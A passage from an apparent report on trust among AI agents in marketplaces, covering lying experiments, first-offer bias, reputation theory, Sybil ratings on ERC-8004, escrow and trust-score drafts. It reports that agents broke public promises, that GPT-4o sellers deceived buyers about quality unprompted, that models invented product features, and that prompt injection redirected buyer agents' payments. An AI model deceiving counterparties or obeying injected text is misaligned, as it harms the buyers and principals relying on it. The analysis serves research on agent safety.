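Agents in a market can also make promises before they act. In *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), groups of five agents played six games for ten rounds each. In each round, every agent wrote a private plan, made a public announcement and then chose an action. Making an announcement carried no penalty, and announcements were not binding.

How often agents took a different action from the one they had announced depended heavily on the game. Claude Opus 4.6 never did so in one game but did so 62% of the time in another. GPT-5.2's rate ranged from 15% to 97%, and Llama 4 Maverick's from 10% to 99%. In the games where this happened most, the agents had usually written the different action in their private plans beforehand.

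Agents sometimes broke their announcements in ways that helped the group. In one game, diners choose between cheap and expensive meals and split the bill. Everyone earns 3 if all order cheap meals and 2 if all order expensive ones, but each diner can gain by ordering an expensive meal, which leaves the others worse off. Groups of Llama agents usually announced expensive orders and then ordered cheap meals, which left everyone better off. GPT agents broke their announcements about as often, but they announced cheap orders and then ordered expensive meals, so they earned 2 each.

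When models were mixed, trusting announcements lowered an agent's earnings. A single Llama agent acted as though the others would do what they had announced, and ordered cheaply when the others promised to do so. Among four GPT agents, it earned 0.82 per round while they earned 2.37. Among four Claude agents, it earned 0.02 while they earned 2.62. The gap appeared in the first round and lasted for all ten, even though the agents saw every broken promise and rated each other's trustworthiness after each round.

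When Claude and GPT played together, they soon began to announce truthfully that they would order expensive meals. Their ratings of how much they trusted each other rose from about 1.3 to 4.0 out of 5, but they still didn't cooperate, so everyone earned 2 instead of 3.

These rates don't show how often agents would lie in a real market. The agents were told to maximise their own outcome and asked separately what they planned to do and what they would say in public, which may have suggested lying. Still, a buyer whose agent trusts promises could lose money to agents that treat promises as non-binding.

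### Accepting the first offer

The strongest evidence of careless buying comes from *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a simulated market at Microsoft. One group of agents received requests from customers, such as a particular meal at a restaurant with live music. These agents could search for businesses, question the businesses' own agents, receive offers and pay. They were told to meet every requirement at the lowest price.

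All the models strongly favoured the first offer they received. They accepted it 60% to 100% of the time, depending on the model and the kind of business, and rarely chose the third. A seller could therefore gain more by answering quickly than by improving its service or cutting its price.

When the search returned 100 businesses instead of three, customers' total gain fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o and by 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a small share of the businesses they found, even though an AI agent may be able to compare every offer each time it buys.

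The researchers also let some businesses manipulate buyers through their descriptions. These businesses used fake awards, invented reviews, warnings about food poisoning at rivals, and text disguised as instructions to the buyer's agent, a technique called prompt injection. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost all of these tactics. Gemini 2.5 Flash resisted most of them but was vulnerable to the strongest prompt injection in the restaurant market. GPT-4o and two small open models were much easier to fool, and prompt injection often led them to send all their payments to the dishonest business.

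Sonnet 4.5 resisted manipulation but still accepted the first offer every time in some of the tests. Businesses in the simulation could not take the money and deliver nothing, so it covers only part of what can go wrong. It also used only models from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

Small models can also rely too much on other agents' answers. In *Epistemic Context Learning*, Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen 2.5-3B, a model with 3 billion parameters, to solve maths problems. Working alone, it got 65% right. It got 86% right when it could read the reasoning of two other agents, one always right and the other always wrong. But when both gave wrong answers, it got 49%, well below its score alone. When it saw only their answers, without the reasoning, it got 5%.

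The model could see how each agent had done on five earlier problems, but it mostly ignored these records. When Zhou and colleagues swapped the two agents' roles, so that the one with the bad record was now right, the model still scored 81%. Ignoring the records did little harm here because the model could judge the reasoning directly, but a buyer often can't judge goods before paying. On coding problems where the untrained model saw only the agents' answers, having it assess their records before it saw those answers raised its score from 50% to 76%.

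### Does the error have one direction?

Whether an agent trusts too much or too little varies by model, even in identical scenarios. GPT-5.6 Sol bought no needless checks, while Sonnet 5 bought 29. A developer therefore can't assume that AI agents in general are too suspicious or too trusting, and has to test the model it plans to use.

Models may also check too much when a task offers them checks and too little when they have to think of checking themselves. Chu and Huang listed each check as an option with a price, and most models bought too many. In Microsoft's market, agents had to wait for another offer or question another seller on their own initiative, and most did too little of this. Sonnet 5 fits this explanation because it readily bought audits but missed what it could learn from ordinary work. The two experiments used different models, though, so the explanation is still a guess.

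Models looked too cautious mainly when their partners had no reason to deceive them, and too trusting when the other side lied or manipulated them. This is partly because of how researchers design their tests. An agent whose teammate is always right can only err by checking too much, while an agent shown fake reviews can only err by believing them. A fair test of an agent's default level of trust would mix honest and dishonest strangers in realistic proportions and count both kinds of mistake.

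An answer would also have to weigh the two kinds of mistake by how much the buyer loses from each. In the trust game, a needless check loses the buyer 0.5. Buying unchecked from a cheat loses 8, which is 7.5 more than the buyer would have lost by checking first. That difference equals 15 needless checks, so an agent that often checks too much could still earn more for its principal than one that is occasionally fooled.

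## When can reputation keep unfamiliar agents honest?

An agent needs fewer checks of its own if it can look up how a seller has treated other buyers. Such a record can also give the seller a reason to stay honest. In the trust game, a seller earns 2 from an honest sale and 6 by cheating. The extra 4 equals the earnings from two honest sales, so the seller does better to stay honest if cheating would lose it more than two later sales. Without a shared record, it can lose only later sales to the buyer it cheated, who may never have planned to return. If buyers share a record, the seller can also lose sales to buyers it hasn't met yet.

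Reputation can keep a seller honest only if its record is accurate and it can't escape that record by changing its name. Both conditions are hard to meet in open markets for agents.

### How a shared record replaces repeated dealings

*Social Norms and Community Enforcement* (Kandori, 1992) showed that people who keep changing partners can sustain cooperation if cheating one partner leads to punishment by others. In one example, this works even though everyone knows only their own experience. Victims respond by cheating their later partners, who do the same, until the cheating gets back to the person who started it. This would work badly in a market, since a single faulty agent could bring all trade to a halt.

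Reputation can keep unfamiliar agents honest when each agent has a visible label, such as "in good standing", that depends on its past conduct. *Social norms, cooperation and inequality* (Dal Bó, 2007) proved that simple local information is enough to support any mutually beneficial outcome among patient agents who meet at random. This result shows that honesty can last but doesn't guarantee it.

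In small groups, members can see for themselves who cheats and refuse to deal with them. Acemoglu and Wolitzky's *Sustaining Cooperation* gives the medieval Maghribi traders and their overseas agents as a well-known example of this community enforcement. An open market is too large for this, so somebody has to keep a record of who cheats.

"The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade" (1990), by Paul Milgrom, Douglass North and Barry Weingast, models such a record keeper as a private judge serving merchants at the medieval Champagne fairs. Before a deal, a merchant can pay the judge a small fee to learn whether the other side has any unpaid judgments. If the other side then cheats, a merchant who paid the fee can appeal, and the judge awards damages. The judge can't force anyone to pay damages, but he records who hasn't, and merchants who consult him can then refuse to deal honestly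 with the debtor.

Each step is in the merchant's own interest. Merchants consult the judge because they can't appeal otherwise, victims report cheats because they may receive damages, and cheats pay those damages because they want to keep trading. Ratings usually give buyers much less reason to take part. An agent that reviews a three-cent purchase does work that benefits later buyers, so there will probably be too few honest reviews. Sellers have more reason to post fake reviews of themselves, because they keep the benefit.

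### Why free identities make distrust necessary

An AI agent that has cheated can often drop its damaged identity and return under a new one, which a merchant at a fair could not easily do. Economists call this change of identity whitewashing. Friedman and Resnick (2001) studied how it affects honesty in *The social cost of cheap pseudonyms*.

In their model, players are randomly paired again in every period. Both earn 1 if they cooperate and 0 if they both cheat. If only one cheats, it earns 2 and the other loses 1. Everyone can see the full history of every identity, but players can take a new identity for free before any period. Some players leave for good after each period, and the same number of genuine newcomers replace them.

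If identities are permanent, players can deter cheating while still cooperating with newcomers. They cooperate with everyone except those who broke this rule in the previous period, and a player gains nothing by cheating as long as no more than half of the players leave each period. If new identities are free, the rule no longer deters cheating, because a player can cheat, earn 2 instead of 1, and return as a newcomer with whom everyone cooperates.

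Honesty can survive if newcomers "pay their dues" by cooperating with veterans who cheat them, in order to become veterans themselves. Suppose that 10% of players are new in each period and that newcomers cooperate with one another. A veteran then earns 1.1 on average and a newcomer loses 0.8. A veteran who cheats another veteran gains 1 now but returns as a newcomer, which makes it 1.9 worse off in the next period. There is a 10% chance that it will have left by then, so its expected loss is 1.71, which is more than it gained by cheating.

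The dues are wasteful because the veteran gains only 1 from cheating a newcomer, who loses 2. If veterans always did this, the average payoff would fall from 1 to 0.91. They could cheat newcomers less often, since 1.71 is more than enough to deter a gain of 1. Cheating in about 58% of periods, chosen by a public random signal, would be just enough to deter it, and the average payoff would fall by about 5%. If 30% of players were new in each period, the same calculation gives a loss of about 18%. Free identities would therefore cause large losses in an open market that attracts many new agents.

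Friedman and Resnick prove that no other arrangement can do much better in a large population where players sometimes make mistakes or a few are malicious. If players distrusted newcomers only after somebody had cheated, a single mistake or one malicious player would be enough to trigger the distrust.

Suspicion of newcomers hurts the market, as the externality argument holds, but it also gives established agents a reason to stay honest. Persuading buyers to trust newcomers would, on its own, make whitewashing (shedding a bad reputation by rejoining under a new identity) profitable again.

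The harm also appears outside the model. Friedman and Resnick describe how a person calling herself Kim spent months deceiving the roughly 400 members of an online support group for parents of premature babies. Afterwards, many parents stopped posting, and members agreed to give a coordinator information to prove who they were. The suspicion put off some genuine newcomers.

An entry fee can replace the dues. In the trust game, a seller that cheats and returns under a new name gains 4 more than an honest seller each time, so a fee of just over 4 for each new identity removes the temptation. An honest seller pays it once and earns it back in about two sales. But sellers that expect only one or two sales will stay out, the drawback Friedman and Resnick point to. A low introductory price doesn't remove the temptation, because a cheat can match it and still profit.

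Friedman and Resnick also propose free identities that nobody can replace. An issuer would give each person one pseudonym for each marketplace, using encryption so that the pseudonym doesn't reveal who the person is. For AI agents, the pseudonym would have to belong to the person or company behind the agent, because one operator can run thousands of agents. This would also limit Sybil identities, where one party pretends to be many independent ones.

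### Why a better reputation can make cheating more tempting

Reputation has a second weakness, even when ratings are truthful. Buyers give more business to a seller with a good record, so that seller has more to steal. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models this trade-off for agents that can abandon their identities.

In the model, sellers attract business through both their average score and the depth of the record behind it. In the numerical example, the volume of business is the square root of the product of the two, each measured from 0 to 1. A seller with a perfect score but only 4% of the maximum record depth therefore gets a fifth of the maximum volume.

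In each period, the seller can serve its customers honestly and earn a fee, or take part of the money they have entrusted to it and start again with a damaged or new reputation. The market may also require a stake, a deposit that the seller forfeits if it cheats. Cheating pays more than honesty in the current period if

(θ − *f* − *s*(1 − *a*))*v* − *k* > 0.

Here *v* is the volume of business, θ is the share of that volume the seller can steal, *f* is the fee rate, and *s* is the stake as a share of volume. *a* is the cost of tying up money in the stake, and *k* is the cost of re-entering the market.

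Suppose a seller can steal half of the money it handles, its fee is 5%, and re-entry costs 0.1. The table shows what it earns in one period without a stake.

| Volume of business | Honest | Cheating |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.005 | −0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.025 | 0.15 |
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.40 |

Cheating becomes profitable once a seller's volume reaches about 0.22. A small seller can't steal enough to cover the cost of re-entry, while one at the top of the market can make eight times its honest income by cheating. A buyer that relaxes its checks because a seller is popular may therefore do so just when cheating is most profitable.

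A large enough stake removes this temptation. At the maximum volume of 1, and with a capital cost of 0.02, the required stake is

*s* = (θ − *f* − *k*)/(1 − *a*) = (0.5 − 0.05 − 0.1)/0.98 ≈ 0.36.

An honest seller then earns its fee of 0.05 minus about 0.007 for the money tied up in the stake, or 0.043. A cheat takes 0.5, loses its stake of 0.357 and pays 0.1 to re-enter, so it also ends up with 0.043. A seller handling $1,000 per period would have to deposit about $357. The formula leaves out the cost of doing the work well, so the required stake is somewhat higher, at about 0.38 if good work costs 0.02 per period.

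Future earnings can deter cheating, as a stake does. In the example without a stake, cheating earns a seller 0.35 more than honesty in the current period. An honest seller earns 0.05 per period, so cheating stops being profitable if it costs the seller at least seven later periods of income, ignoring any discount for delay. If the seller can regain its full volume under a new identity after two periods, it loses only 0.1 in later income, and the market still needs a stake of about 0.27.

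How quickly a cheat can rebuild its reputation therefore matters as much as the price of a new identity. Even if a new identity is free, switching to it can lose a seller months of sales while customers are slow to come back. Anything that lets a seller manufacture a good record quickly, such as fake reviews, weakens this protection.

Patience also determines whether a growing reputation makes a seller more honest or less. Gatta and colleagues write β for the present value of 1 earned in the next period. If reputation changes very slowly, an honest seller's income is worth *fv*/(1 − β). With β at 0.8, each extra unit of business adds 0.25 to the value of staying honest but 0.5 to what the seller can steal, so success makes cheating more tempting. With β at 0.95, the same unit adds 1 to the value of staying honest and still only 0.5 to what the seller can steal, so success makes cheating less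 tempting. In this example, the two amounts are equal when β is 0.9. Sellers with frequent customers have a higher β because their next sale comes sooner.

In the model, forcing a cheat to start again under a new identity usually deters cheating better than letting it continue under the old one with a worse score. If each period's feedback counts for 10% of the score, a seller with a perfect, fully established record could rob all its customers in one period, see its score fall to 0.9, and lose only about 5% of its business. To deter theft, a score therefore has to count it much more heavily than an ordinary bad review.

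A required stake makes business less profitable even when nobody cheats, so honest sellers have less reason to attract more of it. Gatta and colleagues prove that these sellers never put more effort into quality when the required stake rises. Sellers' effort also stays the same or falls as their score rises.

The shares and costs in these calculations are invented, and nobody has measured them in a real agent market. The model also assumes that reviews accurately reflect the seller's conduct, so it leaves out Sybil identities.

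### Do language models respond to reputation?

These theories assume that agents will protect a valuable reputation. Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, tested this with eight language models told to pursue their own long-term interest. In each round, one agent decided whether to accept a loss to give another agent a larger gain. No pair met twice, so the recipient could not return the favour. In some runs, the recipient could post a public message about the other agent, ranging from praise to criticism. Later partners could read these messages before deciding whether to help. The table shows how often agents helped when the game had no fixed end.

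| Model | Without gossip | With gossip |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, reasoning mode | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-4o mini | 36% | 99% |
| o4-mini | 0% | 98% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, chat mode | 0% | 94% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 94% |
| Kimi K2 | 0% | 73% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0% | 69% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8% | 60% |

Every model helped more when others could hear about it. The bottom three results are uncertain because each comes from five runs that varied widely, but the overall effect is very large. Models that never helped a stranger in private helped most of the time when their reputation was at stake.

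Even with gossip, the reasoning models mostly refused to help when they knew which round would be the last. Agents have no reputation to protect in the last round, so they have no reason to help. That removes the reason to help in the round before, and so on back to the start. People behave similarly when they leave a market. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen et al., 2026) cites an earlier study of eBay in which negative feedback on sellers rose by 44% before they left the site. An operator that plans to shut down an agent next week also has little reason to protect the agent's reputation, and buyers may not know about the plan.

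Zhu and colleagues also added two colluding agents that never helped anyone, praised each other and falsely accused the rest. With most models, the honest agents still earned more than the colluders, partly because they compared the gossip with their own experience. This test was milder than an open market, where an agent has no experience with an unfamiliar seller to compare with the reviews, and liars may outnumber honest reviewers.

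Agents cooperated much less when they received a score of 1 or 0 instead of gossip, unless they were also told which number was good. Even then, several models cooperated less than they had with full messages.

Sellers that can choose what to advertise have more ways to exploit ratings. Lei and colleagues built a simulated shop in which GPT-4o controlled both buyers and sellers. Each seller privately chose whether to make a good or poor product, then whether to advertise it as good. The price depended only on the advertised quality, so a seller that lied received the higher price and saved on production. Buyers discovered the true quality after paying and gave a thumbs up or down, which other buyers could see only after a delay.

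Sellers exploited the weaknesses of this rating system without being told to. They deceived buyers less when they could also back a claim with a deposit, which a buyer could win by proving the claim false. The experiment used only one model, which is now old, so it is good evidence that ratings can fail but a poor guide to how often they will.

A related experiment suggests that telling agents to be honest is not enough. In *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), language models wrote product listings while competing with other sellers. Although they were told to be honest, they invented product features in 63% to 80% of listings, depending on the model. The marketplace couldn't check these claims and saw only customers' complaints, some of which were mistaken.

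The obvious response is to lower a seller's rating in proportion to its complaints, but this also punishes honest sellers for mistaken ones. It is too lenient towards highly rated sellers as well, because buyers examine their claims less carefully and so complain less when a claim is false. Yang and colleagues instead ignore complaints up to a rate of about 7.5% and make the penalty larger for sellers with better ratings. The penalty is

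*c*(1 + 3.6*r*) × (complaint rate − 0.075),

where *r* is the seller's rating from 0 to 1 and *c* sets the overall severity. Suppose that *c* is 0.5 and that two sellers each draw complaints from 17.5% of customers. The one with a rating of 0.2, or one star out of five, loses about 0.4 stars. The one with a rating of 0.9, or four and a half stars, loses about 1.1.

The rating system protected buyers partly by sending fewer of them to sellers with poor ratings. Sellers also invented far fewer features when doing so cost them sales, but only after the researchers added a short note each time a seller's rating fell, reminding it to reconsider its behavior. Sellers did not reason about their mistakes in the same way when their instructions merely described the rating system. A real marketplace can set the penalty, but it can't add a note to the instructions of a seller's agent, and a dishonest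 operator has no reason to add one unless falling sales force it to.

### An open registry in practice

All of these experiments gave agents stable identities. But under ERC-8004, a standard for identifying and rating AI agents on Ethereum and compatible blockchains, anyone can create as many identities as they like. In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) collected ERC-8004 records on three blockchains from its launch in January 2026 until 13 May.

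| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file that lists a service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Reviewers flagged as Sybil identities | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with ratings only from flagged reviewers | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of posting a rating | 5.5 cents | 0.42 cents | 0.27 cents |

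The total of 173,473 registrations greatly overstates the number of working agents. More than half of those on Ethereum, and 37% of those on Base, had no link to a file describing the agent. The paper's summary calls the listed services "live", but the count covers services that agents declared, so the number that worked may be lower.

Some empty registrations have innocent explanations. Some companies register identities in bulk and hand them out, as one account linked to a platform called Nookplot did with 6,909 of its 6,975. Others reserve a name before they have anything to offer. But registration doesn't show a buyer that an agent works, let alone that it is honest.

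Even without fraud, the ratings are hard to interpret because the standard has no common scale. Reviewers have used the same field for scores out of 5, scores out of 100, yes-or-no answers and an agent's revenue. On Base, 730 of the 764 values above 100 were revenue figures. An agent that averages everything in this field may be mixing revenue with review scores.

A plain average is also easy to manipulate. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9. A single rating of about −155,000, which the registry would accept, would bring that average down to zero. Limiting ratings to a magnitude of 100 would prevent this, but fake perfect ratings could still raise an agent's average. Raising an agent with *n* ratings from an average of *m* to 90 would take *n*(90 − *m*)/10 perfect ratings, rounded up, so an agent with three ratings averaging 80 would need only three more. One perfect rating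 was enough for the median agent on each blockchain.

Reviewers also didn't have to buy anything. Between 98.7% and 100% of ratings included neither proof of payment nor a link to a task. On Base, only 6.2% of reviewers had ever made the kind of payment that x402 uses, though some of the others may have paid another way or used a free service.

The registry stops owners from rating their own agents, but they can get around this by creating another wallet. On Base, a cheat could give its new identity a hundred perfect ratings for 27 cents. If buyers believed those ratings, the cheat would lose almost no income after abandoning its old identity, and the deterrent in Gatta and colleagues' model would shrink to little more than the cost of re-entry.

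### How the researchers identified Sybil reviewers

A new wallet needs some of the blockchain's own currency to pay transaction fees, so someone usually has to send it some first. Xiong and colleagues traced each reviewer's wallet back to the account that first funded it, then to the account that first funded that one, and so on. They flagged reviewers whose funding led back to the same account, including across different blockchains. They left out funding from smart contracts, which are programs that run on a blockchain, to avoid grouping people who had merely used the same program.

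This method can flag innocent reviewers. A cryptocurrency exchange may send money to thousands of unrelated customers from one ordinary account, and tracing payments further back makes it more likely that two strangers' money will lead to the same exchange. A company that gives its users a little currency to get started would also make them look like one person.

The funding test can also miss careful cheats. An operator could fund each wallet from a different exchange, or send the money through a smart contract. Xiong and colleagues checked who had used one such contract on Base and found that a single operator had funded 80 wallets through it. Each wallet gave a perfect score to ten agents, and 79 of the wallets never made another transaction. The funding test used for the main figures leaves out contracts, so by itself it would not have linked these wallets.

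The percentages in the table are therefore rough estimates that could be too high or too low. Still, the reviewers seem unlikely to all be customers of the same exchange, because some of their behaviour looks much more like a program's. On BNB Smart Chain, 20 wallets with a common funder wrote 21,863 ratings, about three quarters of the total, and 73% of those ratings gave the same score of 70.

Shared control doesn't prove that the ratings were meant to promote an agent. On Ethereum, the flagged ratings raised scores by a median of 11 points among agents with both kinds of reviewer. On BNB Smart Chain, they lowered scores by a median of 9 points, and on Base they made almost no difference. Some flagged ratings may be attacks on rivals, and others may be tests or automated assessments. Whatever the purpose of the ratings, a buyer may mistake one opinion for 20.

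### Can better rules rescue the ratings?

Xiong and colleagues shared their findings with the team behind the standard. Their recommendations include using a fixed scale for each kind of rating and replacing the average with a median, so that one extreme rating can't decide the result. A median protects an agent with a thousand honest ratings well, but the average rated agent on Base has only about four. Five fake ratings would outnumber those and cost just over a cent in total.

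Requiring proof of payment would help more, but a seller can use a second wallet to buy from itself. It gets its money back apart from any fees, so a fake review costs only the fees on the sale. Giving more weight to reviewers who have spent more has the same weakness. The researchers also recommend limiting the influence of each funder or verified identity instead of each wallet. This directly addresses sellers using multiple wallets, but it depends on identifying who controls them.

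The data end in May 2026, so they don't cover any later revision of the standard. But in October, Gatta and colleagues still described ERC-8004 as a system that doesn't tie agents to verified people or companies and leaves each marketplace to decide how to combine ratings.

The registry's function for averaging ratings requires the buying agent to choose which reviewers to count. The agent could count only those it has independent reason to trust, such as companies whose identity it has verified or reviewers whose past ratings matched its own experience. Ratings from fake wallets would then have no effect, however many there were. But most sellers would have no ratings from those trusted reviewers, and the agent would have to treat these sellers as strangers.

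## What can checks, deposits and escrow do that reputation cannot?

Checks, deposits and escrow can protect a buyer even when the seller has no ratings the buyer can trust. But someone still has to tell good work from bad, and that judge can make mistakes or take bribes.

### Six grounds for trust

*Inter-Agent Trust Models* (Hu and Rong, 2025) compares six grounds on which one agent might trust another. Hu and Rong drew on protocol designs and earlier research and ran no experiments. The table summarizes their comparison and adds who is likely to bear the cost.

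| Ground | What it establishes | Who pays | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credential | An outside issuer vouches for the seller's identity or qualifications | The seller pays the issuer | Whether the issuer was careful, and how the seller has behaved since |
| Self-description | What the seller says it can do | Almost nobody, since a description is nearly free | Whether any of it is true |
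| Proof | A particular program ran, or a particular party signed an order | Usually the seller, in computing time or special hardware | Whether the program or the order was any good |
| Stake | The seller loses money if someone shows that it cheated | The seller, whose money is tied up | Whether anyone will detect the cheating |
| Reputation | How earlier buyers rated the seller | Reviewers, in effort, and newcomers, in lost sales | Whether the ratings are real and the seller will stay honest |
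| Constraint | The most harm the other agent can do | The buyer, in set-up work and missed deals | How the other agent behaves within the limit |

Proofs are easy to overrate because a purchase can be authorised and still go wrong. Under the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google introduced with PayPal and others, an agent presents a signed record of what its principal authorised. Suppose a principal authorises up to $500 for a laptop, and the agent spends $480 at a fake shop. The signature is valid and the amount is within the limit, but the laptop never arrives. As Hu and Rong point out, the record proves authorisation, not that the agent reasoned well.

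Proof of identity has the same limit. It shows that an agent controls a certain key or belongs to a certain company, which helps a victim find someone to blame, but a known company can still sell bad work. Even a cryptographic proof that a seller ran a particular language model on the buyer's question doesn't show that the answer is right.

Hu and Rong conclude that no single ground for trust is enough. A deposit, for example, works only if a proof or a reviewer can establish that the seller cheated. Constraint depends least on the others, because it works even when the buyer knows nothing about the seller. The single-use virtual cards that Stripe issues for Muse are one such constraint, since a dishonest shop can't charge the card again.

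### How an escrowed job works

Crapis, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *ERC-8183*, propose a standard way for agents on Ethereum and compatible blockchains to keep a payment in escrow until someone has accepted the work. It was still a draft in late November 2026. A job has a client, a provider and an evaluator, and it runs as follows:

1. The client creates the job, names the evaluator and sets a deadline.
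2. The client and provider agree on a price, and the client pays it into the contract.
3. The provider does the work and submits a reference to it, such as a digital fingerprint of the file.
4. The evaluator approves the work, which pays the provider, or rejects it, which refunds the client.
5. If the evaluator has done neither by the deadline, anyone can trigger a refund to the client.

Once the client has paid, it can't take the money back on its own, so the provider can start work safely. But this protection depends entirely on the evaluator, because the contract doesn't check the work and the proposal has no appeal or dispute process.

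The rules let the client be the evaluator. A dishonest client could then take good work and reject it, or wait for the deadline and collect the refund. In the *ERC-8183* discussion thread, one commenter asks why the client can't release the money directly, which would be faster when nobody disputes the work. Under the current rules, a client can do this only as the evaluator, which also lets it reject the work.

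The trust game shows how accurate an independent evaluator has to be. A cheat spends 2 to win a payment of 8, so cheating becomes profitable if the evaluator wrongly approves more than 25% of worthless work. Honest sellers spend 6 on the goods, so they stop making a profit once the evaluator wrongly rejects 25% of good work.

A cheat could also bribe the evaluator with almost 4 per job and still earn more than an honest seller. The evaluator's ordinary fee can bias it toward approval too. In the proposal's sample code, it can earn a percentage of the price for approving a job but gets nothing for rejecting one. A developer testing an evaluation service reported in the *ERC-8183* discussion thread switching to a fixed fee per evaluation to suit small jobs. That would remove the bias only if the evaluator also received the fee for rejections.

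A program can act as the evaluator when the work is easy to verify, such as delivering a set amount of a currency. For subjective work, such as a market report, the evaluator is likely to be another AI agent. Mao and colleagues note that such evaluators make trade in subjective work possible but give attackers a new target. Crapis and colleagues suggest using reputation or deposits to keep evaluators honest on valuable jobs. The client therefore needs a reason to trust the evaluator instead of the provider. This is still an improvement if a few evaluators judge thousands of jobs, because clients can learn much more about each evaluator than about each provider.

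### Capping what fake identities can take

*AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) assumes that some sellers will cheat and limits how much they can take at once. It keeps a network of trust links between agents, and each link has a dollar limit. If A trusts B for $10 and B trusts C for $10, A can pay C up to $10, even though A and C have never met. A larger payment can use several chains of links.

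Each payment ties up capacity on the links it uses until the buyer reports on the result. A good report frees the capacity and creates a direct link from the buyer to the seller, worth the amount paid. A bad report destroys the capacity. If the buyer doesn't report in time, the capacity becomes available again.

Fake identities don't raise the limit, because they bring no new links from honest agents. If honest agents have extended a total of $20 in credit to a cheat, they can have at most $20 at risk at any moment, whether the cheat has one identity or thousands.

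Zhang and colleagues compared their system, AgentValve, with two simpler rules that let buyers spend more on sellers with more positive ratings or more reported sales. They set all three to allow the same spending when a cheat had one fake identity. With 10,000 fake identities, the simpler rules allowed 10,000 times as much, while AgentValve's limit stayed the same. The limit also follows from a mathematical proof, so the test mainly confirms that the program works as designed. The simpler rules were easy to beat because they made no attempt to spot fakes.

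The limit also blocks honest trade. In a sparse network built from Ethereum transactions, only 13% to 50% of sampled payments went through, depending on how many links and chains a payment could use. For 44% of the payments, no combination of chains could have carried the full amount. In a much denser artificial network, nearly all payments went through when they could use more links and chains.

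A new seller can get its first link by paying a non-refundable fee equal to the link's capacity. A cheat that pays $10 to join and then steals $10 gains nothing. But if it first makes honest $10 sales to ten different buyers, each of them will trust it for $10, so together with the original link it could steal up to $110. A successful seller therefore still has more to steal, although AgentValve at least quantifies how much.

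The limit also applies only to losses at any one time. If buyers don't notice bad work before the reporting deadline, the capacity comes back and the seller can cheat them again. Malicious buyers can also stop honest buyers from using the same links by making payments and withholding their reports.

### Agents that sincerely overstate their abilities

Deposits and escrow deter sellers who know they are cheating. *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* (Mittal, 2026) looks at agents that sincerely but wrongly believe they can do a job. In one example, a planning agent hires another agent to summarise the clauses in a contract that set out who must compensate whom. The hired agent runs on a cheaper model and mixes up the parties, but it returns a neat summary with no sign of doubt. Such an agent would willingly post a deposit because it wouldn't expect to lose the money.

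Errors build up when agents hire other agents. If three agents in a chain are each right 85% of the time and their errors are independent, the final result is right about 61% of the time (0.85 × 0.85 × 0.85). Mittal also simulated a market in which poor agents were right 55% of the time and good ones 92%. A chain of five poor agents without checks was right about 5% of the time, compared with more than 80% for a chain of five good agents with a check after each step that caught half of the errors.

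That comparison changes both the agents and the checks. The same formula gives the two missing cases:

| Five-step chain | No checks | Checks that catch half of errors |
|---|---|---|
| Each agent right 55% of the time | 5% | 28% |
| Each agent right 92% of the time | 66% | 82% |

Better agents therefore account for more of the improvement than the checks do. The calculation also assumes that someone corrects every error a check catches, which costs extra. A checker that runs on the same model as the agent it checks may miss the same mistakes.

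Checking can also make the agents themselves more reliable. In Mittal's model, sellers must pay to become more reliable. When buyers can't verify claims, a reliable agent wins no more business than one that falsely claims to be reliable, so almost every seller stops paying. When buyers test sellers and remember the results, so that bluffing costs more than it earns, 58% of sellers invest in reliability. These results come from theory and a simulation with assumed numbers, and Mittal tested no real agents.

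A buyer can test a seller by giving it tasks whose answers the buyer already knows. If the buyer sets ten such tasks and accepts any agent that gets at least eight right, about 96% of Mittal's good agents would pass, along with 10% of the poor ones. This is a useful filter, but ten tests may cost more than a small job is worth.

Independent testers could spread this cost by publishing results that many buyers use. Mittal suggests that testers publish enough detail for others to repeat the test, and that results expire after a set period or when the seller changes its model. A competence test doesn't detect dishonesty, since a dishonest seller can do well on it and then deliver nothing.

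### Proposed standards for trust scores

Several drafts submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards, propose standard ways to score agents. They are proposals from individuals, and the IETF has not adopted them. Anyone can submit such a draft, it lapses after six months unless the author renews it, and the IETF says people should cite it only as work in progress.

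*Trust Scoring and Identity Verification for Autonomous AI Agent Payment Transactions* (Sharif, 2026) uses a paying agent's trust score to set its spending limit. The score runs from 0 to 100 and gives equal weight to verified code, successful transactions, consistent behaviour, time in service and a lack of suspicious events. An agent scoring below 20 can spend nothing, one scoring 20 to 39 can spend up to $10 per payment, and one scoring 80 or more can spend up to $50,000.

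Each successful transaction, whatever its size, adds half a point, up to a bonus of 30, so sixty one-cent purchases would earn the same bonus as sixty large ones. Payments between one developer's own agents earn nothing, but two developers could get around this by trading with each other. Minimum waiting periods slow such schemes, since an agent needs at least 51 days to climb from the $10 limit to the $50,000 one. In June 2026, Sharif replaced this draft with a broader one, *ATTP* (2026), which expires on 5 December 2026.

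*AGTP Trust and Verification Specification* (Hood, 2026) scores an agent's behaviour separately from verifying its identity. An agent with a fully verified identity can have a behaviour score of 0.30 out of 1, while an unverified one can have 0.85. New agents start near 0.5, which the draft defines as neutral, so a buyer shouldn't read that score as a 50% chance that the agent is honest. The draft lets competing providers choose their own scoring formulas, as credit bureaus do, so two providers could score the same agent very differently.

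A third draft, Hori's *Agent Quality Graph (AQG)* (2026), would base scores on records of which agents delegate work to which others and how that work turned out. Like any reputation system, it would have to keep colluding agents from inventing those records.

### A $1 purchase and a $10,000 purchase

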